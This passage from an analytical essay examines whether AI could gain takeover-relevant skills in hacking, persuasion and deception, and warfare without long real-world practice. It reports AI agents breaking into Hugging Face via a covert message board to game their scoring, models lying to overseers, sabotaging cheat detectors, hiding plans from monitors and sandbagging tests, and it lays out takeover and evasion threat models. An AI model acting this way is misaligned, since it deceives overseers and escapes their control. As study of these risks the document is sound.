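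Even closely related skills don't always improve together. AISI and its American counterpart tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on a simulated network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. If so, Kimi K3 gained less of the skill through imitation than the stronger models had gained from their own training.

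### Cheap attempts and quick answers

Software is unusually easy to practise on. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for less than $20,000 in total. It found dozens of flaws, including one that everybody had overlooked for 27 years. At under $20 a run, a model doesn't need to succeed often. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

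1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An AI system that succeeds in only 0.3 percent of its attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. The attempts can all run at the same time, and none harms anybody or alerts the people who use the program.

The results also come quickly. For the type of flaw that Anthropic's researchers concentrated on, an automatic tool can check whether a flaw is real. They sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. ExploitBench, another of the tests that Cheng and colleagues used, automatically checks for 16 stages of progress towards a complete attack. An AI developer could use such checks to reward a model for partial progress.

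Finally, hackers can practice in a setting that is almost the real one. A practice copy of a browser is the same program that millions of people use, so an attack that works on the copy will often work elsewhere. The drone racers in Zurich, by contrast, had to correct their simulator with recordings of real flight, because no simulator matches the air exactly.

Because of these advantages, skeptics like Reed can accept the results without giving up their position. Reed already treated programming as the main exception to the claim that AI lacks records of people doing the work, and hacking is close to programming. The results are harder to reconcile with the view that all real-world skills need long practice in the world, because Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and browser after training mostly on text and artificial tasks.

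### Break-ins outside the tests

The clearest case of AI agents attacking a live target was unintended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board they weren't supposed to have. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. They reached the database behind Hugging Face's live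 service, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Hugging Face was a working company with staff and customers, and no one had prepared it as an exercise, so the skill that the agents showed in tests carried over to at least one real target. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity connected with its agents. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed a few incidents of their own. However, a notification doesn't always mean that an agent got in, and these targets may have been easy.

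AI models have also found many flaws in software that people use every day. By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws that the model rated as serious. Security professionals reviewed 198 of its reports and gave exactly the same rating in 89 percent of them. However, attackers never exploit most recorded flaws, so the number found doesn't show how many break-ins would follow.

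The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined 21 large organizations that had access to Mythos Preview. The organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of AI use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, and perhaps a smaller one in finding them.

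### Defenders who fight back

Skeptics can point out that breaking into a computer is only one part of an operation. An AI seeking power would also have to stay inside undetected, keep its access when the owners repair their systems, and turn that access into something useful. Zero Energy tested little of this. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and had to leave out one of Windows' security features. A mistake in the set-up let the models start further inside the network than AISI had planned. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

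The security company Irregular tested evasion, and its results favour the skeptics. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52 percent on evasion, against 51 for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is what we would expect if the practice objection is right, because a model can check by itself whether an attack works but needs an opponent to learn whether anyone would notice it. This is only one comparison between two models, though, and GPT-6 Astra improved a great deal overall, solving 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

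An alert opponent also removes the advantage of cheap attempts. Suppose again that each attempt succeeds 0.3 percent of the time, but defenders notice 1 percent of the failed ones and then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)d),

where d is the share of failures that the defenders notice. It comes to 23 percent, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. If the defenders notice 10 percent of failures, it drops to 3 percent.

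Defenders can use the same models. In a US government contest in 2025, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws planted by the organizers, and repaired 43 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes have helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can repair a program before releasing it. An AI will not easily outdo everyone else combined, which is Bostrom's standard for a superpower, while its opponents have models almost as good.

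Those who take the danger seriously reply that an attacker can avoid strong defences. An AI trying to get money or computing power doesn't need to take them from any particular organization. Even if it could break into only 1 percent of organizations, it would have a 99 percent chance of getting into at least one of 500, provided that an alarm at one didn't protect the rest. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that the centre's head, Richard Horne, says AI lets attackers use long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale but has not invented new kinds of attack. An attacker can also make most of its mistakes on a private copy of the software and approach the live target only with an attack that already works, which gives defenders fewer chances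 to notice it.

Repairs are slow as well. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay came from Anthropic having professionals check the most serious reports before sending them to the developers. Defenders have to find the flaw, write the repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get everyone to install it, and much of that work still depends on people.

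None of these replies shows that an AI could remain hidden inside a well-defended organization for months, which a secret bid for power would probably require. AISI said in April that it would build networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. If models that had never faced such defenders beat them on the first attempt, that would largely refute the practice objection for hacking. If they failed at first and improved over many rounds, skeptics would be right that evasion takes practice. But some of that practice could also take place on a computer, with one copy of a model attacking a network and another defending it.

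## Can AI persuade and deceive people without long practice on them?

An AI that couldn't break into a well-defended organization might instead get somebody inside to help. Bostrom calls this ability social manipulation, but it combines skills that may take very different amounts of practice. Persuasion means changing people's minds. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Deception means causing false beliefs, which a single message can do. Sustained concealment means keeping a deception going while others look for it, and a secret bid for power might require months of concealment.

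### Dogs, toys and chaotic brains

Barak and Edelman, whose main argument concerns long-term strategy, also doubt that superior intelligence gives much power over people. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little a cleverer mind helps. These examples show that intelligence may achieve little against somebody who badly wants to keep something. But a dog can't follow an argument, whereas adults can and sometimes change their minds because of one.

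AI Impacts gives a more technical reason, based on chaos in the brain. A manipulator with enormous computing power might copy a person's brain into a computer, try thousands of sentences on the copy and say whichever worked best. But networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and small errors in predicting them typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. Even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. If the errors took a full second to grow that much, a copy a million times more accurate would match for only about 14 seconds longer.

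AI Impacts suggests that over longer periods, a detailed simulation might predict a person's behavior less well than simple rules of thumb, just as historical averages predict the weather far ahead better than a detailed model does. People already have good rules of thumb for one another, partly because they can use a brain of the same design to imagine themselves in someone else's place.

AI Impacts adds that some of the brain's activity isn't chaotic, and that chaotic activity can have predictable averages. For example, we can predict that most people would refuse to give a stranger their house keys without simulating their brains. So the argument from chaos works against an AI choosing the perfect words for one particular person by simulating them, but an AI could still find words that work on many people. AI Impacts proposed studying the most effective human brainwashing to see how effective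 persuasion can get, but had not done so.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They emphasize how much the persuaded person stands to lose. In many experiments, participants only say whether they agree with a statement, and they lose nothing by doing so. Some studies ask participants to donate to charity, but people often do that willingly.

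### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

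Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten proposals themselves and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Change in points |
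|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None required | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.9 years of competition on average | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
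| AI limited to human speed and message length | Written instructions | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | Written instructions | About 12.9 |

Among people who opposed a proposal at first, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the ability of each human persuader in the first two studies, and no estimate was above the AI average.

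The AI systems were general models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and they were instructed to persuade by providing information. The choice of this strategy drew on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Hackenburg, which had tested eight strategies on thousands of people. Humans had therefore already done some of the trial and error. Still, a model that could use the result immediately did better than canvassers who had held thousands of conversations. That is strong evidence against the claim that a persuader must personally practise on people for years.

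The AI won mainly by saying more. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Barak and Edelman could fairly cite this tie as support, since it suggests the AI had no special talent for choosing words. But an AI trying to win people over would have no reason to write at human speed.

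The result also shows that the argument from chaos matters little for ordinary persuasion. The AI beat the humans on all ten proposals without simulating anyone's brain, and it used the same basic strategy on everyone. In the earlier study, tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether people would donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much. The text format probably helped the AI, because fundraisers usually talk to people in person. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or trusted colleague might have done much better.

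Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. For lasting support, an AI would have to keep talking to people, or get them to do something irreversible soon after the conversation.

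### When people can walk away

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a paid conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

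Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved it by 21. This doesn't show that secrecy makes arguments weaker, because people may rarely have raised the policy with the covert chatbot, and they had weeks to forget what it told them. But both would also happen outside an experiment, where a chatbot can't make anyone sit through a debate. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

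Covert influence can be much stronger when people rely on an AI to do a job. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a farm advice programme with the help of an AI agent. The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers tossed a coin to decide which option each agent would favour, without telling the analysts. The analysts chose their agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Those who started with the opposite view switched in 60 percent of cases, and about half the analysts later considered the final recommendation mostly their own.

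The agents had less influence on whether to expand the programme, because the analysts could compare their results with a fixed threshold. About 54 percent of analysts favoured expansion when the agent recommended it, and 36 percent when the agent advised against it. Anthropic had made the agents' preferences unusually strong. The experiment suggests that an AI adviser has most influence over technical choices where people have neither a firm opinion nor a clear standard. An AI inside a company could influence many such choices without having to win a political argument.

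Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) found a similar result for shopping in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People picked sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot tried to persuade them. The participants still received a book they had agreed to take, so they lost little.

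Warnings can help people resist persuasion by AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people, in which a chatbot persuaded them less when a notice disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a similar effect when they warned people that ChatGPT was politically biased. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that only labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. People seem to become more cautious when they learn about a speaker's motives, and an AI with bad intentions would try to hide its motives.

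The evidence from elections is also mixed. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that after a short conversation with a partisan chatbot, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the US. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of such effects outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so this doesn't prove it isn't happening, but somebody would probably have noticed if AI could easily move elections by ten points.

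None of these experiments refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, because hardly anyone in them had much to lose. A 2024 study of phishing (sending deceptive emails to steal information) came somewhat closer. Fred Heiding and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. When an AI had researched and written the emails by itself, 54 percent of the group clicked a link, compared with 12 percent for ordinary junk mail. Emails by human experts did as well as the AI's, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the AI was far weaker than today's models.

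An AI that needs just one accomplice doesn't have to be good at persuading the average person, because it could approach many people. But those who refused might report it. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would agree to help, one in a hundred of the others would report the approach, and a single report would end the plan. The AI would then have only about a 1 percent chance of finding a helper before someone reported it. So it would also have to judge whom it could safely ask, and none of the persuasion experiments measured that skill.

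### Where deception comes from

An AI can give people false beliefs without planning to deceive them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were barely better than chance at telling which partners had made things up. But a takeover would require an AI to deceive people on purpose, or at least to mislead them reliably whenever that served its goal.

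The best-known early example is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy and negotiate with the other players. It learned to write messages from about 40,000 games between people. Meta tried to make it honest by training it to write messages that matched the moves it intended to make. Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. But Peter Park and colleagues examined its games and found that it had also tricked people. In one game, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone did so.

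Cicero was trained on millions of messages between Diplomacy players, who often deceive each other, and general language models are trained on far more text. To predict the next line of a crime novel or a fraudster's email, a model has to learn what liars say and what their victims are likely to believe. In 2023, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, had GPT-4 play a stock trader who was under pressure to make money and received an illegal inside tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then, without being told to lie, gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

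Reinforcement learning can provide more direct practice. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that people were likely to approve. The model got no better at difficult reading questions, but it got better at making wrong answers look right. The share of its wrong answers that human judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 points on programming tasks. The researchers had not asked for deception, but on hard questions a convincing wrong answer could win as much approval as a correct one.

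A model can also learn to deceive as a side effect of learning to cheat. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to give false accounts of its goals. In 12 percent of trials, it tried to weaken a program meant to detect cheating. Most of these side effects disappeared if the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. This suggests that the model had learned from human writing that people who break one rule tend to break others, and that rewarding it for cheating had pushed it towards behaving like such a person.

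Agents that real companies use do similar things. Four leading AI companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents they used internally. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), counts deception in about 25 of 44 incidents of misbehaviour and reports that five could have fooled users even on closer inspection. Somebody had already identified these incidents as bad, so they don't show how often agents deceive people in general. The summary attributes the related problem of cheating on long tasks to training that rewards results instead of honest effort.

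Skeptics are right that AI models learn to deceive from experience. The models learn much of the skill from human text and some of it from being rewarded when they fool a judge. But they acquired it during ordinary training meant to teach them something else, and they didn't need years of practice at deceiving people in the world.

### Keeping a deception going

A single successful lie is little evidence of how long an AI could keep a secret. Suppose a deceptive AI has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each day. It would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. At a daily risk of 0.1 percent, its chance of lasting a year would be 69 percent. But if ten copies each ran that risk independently, and the discovery of one exposed them all, their chance of lasting a year would be less than 3 percent.

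One group of AI accounts went unexposed for four months. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which researchers secretly had 34 AI accounts post in an online discussion forum. The accounts wrote more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities, and moderators and users objected only after the experiment was over. But the forum's users had little reason to suspect the accounts, which only had to write comments. An AI hiding inside a company would have to keep its story consistent with computer records and with what it had told other people, while specialists checked both.

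Developers are not sure how well their models could persuade or deceive people without long practice. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (an AI acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". In tests, its model Mythos 5 had misled evaluators or users about the quality of its work, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that the models may be more capable than believed. One source of doubt, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026), is that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, and they could deliberately do badly.

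METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR says its conclusions did not change as a result.

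METR's judgment implies that current models are not good enough at the skills a catastrophe would require, which supports the skeptics for now. But it gives no reason to think that those skills will take long to acquire. These limits are reassuring only until a more capable model arrives, and the jump in hacking ability between two Anthropic models shows how soon that can happen.

### A billion conversations a week

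Chatbots now talk with over a billion people a week, far more than any human persuader could meet in a lifetime. A model doesn't learn from these conversations as they happen. They could give it the practice that skeptics say is missing only if the developer collects them, decides which ones went well and trains a later version on the result.

When developers do this, the model learns whatever they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained with extra weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people and agreed with bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In a 2024 study with simulated users, Marcus Williams and colleagues rewarded models for positive feedback, and some learned to manipulate users. Even when only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognize them and treat everyone else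 normally.

Most conversations are poor training material for persuasion, because they don't record what the user believed before and afterwards, or what would have happened if the chatbot had said something else. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments recorded the change in opinion for about 16,000 conversations. The UK's AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts, partly because somebody could use them to train persuasive models. In the 2025 study of eight strategies, special training made some models up to 51 percent more persuasive, so this kind of practice helps.

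A company with a billion users could give an AI far more practice at persuasion by trying different messages on randomly chosen users. Advertising gives companies a reason to do this, and purchases are easy to record. A developer could therefore supply the missing practice, although an AI could not use it in secret unless it could also influence its own training.

Those users give the chatbot much less practice at sustained concealment, since few of them try to catch it in a long-running deception. The people who do try are mostly developers and outside testers, and if developers also use the findings in training, the model can learn to hide its plans. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. At first this reduced the cheating, but with enough training the model went back to cheating and no longer revealed its plans.

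## Could an AI fight a war without having fought one?

A company with a billion users can let an AI practise persuasion by trying different messages on them, but war offers no such practice. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the loser may not get a second chance. The practice objection is therefore stronger for war than for any other skill in the takeover stories. But war takes many skills, from flying a jet to deciding when to make peace, and some are much easier to practise than others.

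### Why simple things are hard in war

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz uses "friction" to mean what separates real war from war on paper. An army consists of individuals, any of whom can hold it up, so it is less simple than it looks. Fog hides the enemy or delays a report, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Clausewitz compares fighting to moving in water, and says that theorists who have never plunged in can only teach people how to walk. He thinks friction "can never be learnt theoretically".

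Small delays add up because an operation often has to wait for its slowest part. Suppose that ten battalions must arrive before an attack can begin, and each is an hour late on average. If the delays are independent, and most are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution), the last battalion will on average be late by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 hours.

This kind of friction is unpredictable in detail but fairly regular on average, so a planner who knows the usual delays can allow for it. A computer would probably do this better than most people.

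Averages help much less against an enemy who is trying to spoil the plan. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 US military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He expected the Americans to intercept radio messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle. His surprise attack with missiles and small boats would have sunk 16 warships. The organizers put the ships back into the exercise and restricted what he could do next.

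### Cheap prediction and scarce data

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why better prediction wouldn't remove these difficulties. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the available data, and "judgment" to mean deciding which outcomes are worth having. As AI makes prediction easier, they argue, good data and human judgment become more valuable, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. In war, reliable data is usually scarce and many of the judgments are hard.

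| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (a weapon may hit the wrong target) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about armies that use AI as a tool. A hostile AI with its own goals would already know which outcomes it wanted and wouldn't need politicians, generals and allies to agree on them, so their point about judgment applies less to it. Their point about data still applies, and so does their warning that if AI gets good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will "attempt to change the problem".

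Even a superhuman AI can fail when an opponent does this. In 2022, researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games, mostly by tricking KataGo into misjudging a large ring of stones. An amateur player learned the trick and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. But the researchers found the weakness by playing a copy of KataGo many times, and people fighting a hostile AI might not have a copy to practise on.

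### No practice invasions

Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that an AI couldn't get the missing experience from a simulator. He was answering a reader who thought an AI could simulate the real world and learn by self-play, as it can with chess, because the laws of physics are the world's rules.

Lee's example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By 2021, its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times as far as a typical American drives in a lifetime. When Lee wrote, the cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they still had trouble with unusual traffic and with following a police officer's directions. To simulate the officer accurately, Waymo would have to simulate a human brain. Its simulator is as good as it is because engineers can check it against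 tens of millions of miles of real driving.

Suppose China wanted an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan. It could build a simulation of the Taiwan Strait. But the AI would also need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan or its allies have secret weapons, how good morale is on both sides, and whether the American public would support intervention. Lee points out that an AI can't deduce these facts from first principles. And China couldn't stage "practice invasions" to find out where its simulation was wrong.

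An AI also can't learn from a simulator about a problem that the designers left out. Lee gives the example of fuel sloshing around in a rocket's tank, which can throw the rocket off course. A simulated rocket will have this fault only if its designers knew to include it. Unlike a chess game played on a computer, a simulated war is a different and probably easier problem than the real thing. Lee concludes that AI would have to collect data by the same slow methods as people, who could meanwhile use AI to build simulators of their own.

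Lee noted that Waymo didn't yet carry passengers on freeways, but it has done so since November 2025. The change fits the argument, because Waymo had driven many more real miles by then.

The questions about Taiwan are less of an obstacle than Lee suggests, because most of them concern secrets. Spies or hackers could find out where the troops are, and human planners need the same information. Morale is harder to predict because it depends partly on what happens once the fighting starts. In February 2022, for example, many Western experts wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. An AI could vary the unknown facts in its simulation, as engineers do when they train a robot, and look for a plan that works in most versions. The plan would still fail if the enemy did something outside the range the AI had tried.

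### Pilots and drones

AI has made the most progress in combat between two aircraft. In August 2020, an AI made by Heron Systems beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in an F-16 simulator (Host, 2020, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). It had practised for the equivalent of about 12 years of flying (Futurism, *AI fighter jet obliterates human*). But *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (The Next Web, 2020) points out that a machine in a simulator has perfect information, which nobody has in war.

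DARPA, the US military's research agency, then put AI pilots into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing software. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code. Edwards Air Force Base says the teams went from installing the AI to flying mock dogfights against a human pilot in less than a year. Defense One (2024) reports that the programme's manager declined to say who won, because the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe.

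DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was flying a standard F-16, with a pilot on board who could take over by flipping a switch. The following month, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) described 27 successful intercepts of a real jet in eight flights. This time the AI tracked its target with an infrared sensor instead of receiving simulated data. But an intercept only requires the AI to get into a good position, and the target was a training jet taking part in a test.

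So AI pilots needed some real flights, but not many, to use what they had learned in a simulator, and human engineers did much of the correcting. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, but that combat at longer distances is still to come. Long-range combat is harder because a pilot has to work out where the enemy is from incomplete sensor data. DARPA's programme manager said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how AI would perform in the fog and friction of modern war.

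### Strategy in games and simulated crises

Strategy games let an AI easily practise against an opponent who hides information. In StarCraft, players gather resources and build armies, and see only what their own units see. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games, then played against a league of other AI players, some of them trained only to find its weaknesses. In 2019, it ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. It had beaten a professional known as MaNa five times in a row in December 2018, but MaNa won a later match against a new version by repeatedly landing a few units in its base, which made its whole army march back and forth. That version had trained for less time and had a more restricted view of the map, but it clearly couldn't counter a simple trick.

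AlphaStar shows that an AI can learn strategy by self-play despite hidden information and a clever opponent. But StarCraft has fixed rules, and no player can invent a new weapon or appeal to public opinion.

Language models can deal with a wider range of situations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models in a crisis assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

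| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 played cautiously when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned to ignore its threats, but it suddenly escalated when it was about to lose at a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini noticed that repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of one.

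If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that GPT-5.2's six losses would include all four games without a deadline. But as Payne notes, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain the change.

The models often predicted each other well as long as their opponents behaved as before, but failed badly when an opponent changed its behavior. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect an enemy to exploit this weakness. No model chose one of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Being unable to compromise is a serious fault in a leader, but a game that always has a winner gives players little reason to compromise.

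These results are weak evidence about whether an AI could win a real crisis. The models played only one another, and they were weaker than today's best. The simulation's rules also determined whether a threat worked, and nobody can check those rules against a series of real nuclear crises. Payne summarizes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. How the researchers described the situation also strongly affected the models' choices. Similarly, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but took part when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game.

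*Not Yet* (2026) reports that human strategies also beat those of language models in a tournament of a much simpler contest, the Colonel Blotto game. Each player secretly divides an army among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. The most successful people concentrated their troops on five battlefields but still sent some to the other four, while the models tended to choose obvious number patterns. This gap might not last, because an AI could easily practise Blotto on a computer, but practice would help much less with a real crisis, where nobody knows the correct rules.

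### What Ukraine's battlefield data contain

The war in Ukraine has produced more data for training military AI than any earlier war. The Straits Times' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* reports that in January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced a system for letting allies use the data, which includes combat statistics and millions of hours of drone footage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes the resulting platform, Avengers Labs, which contains 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. An AI trained on these frames analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets.

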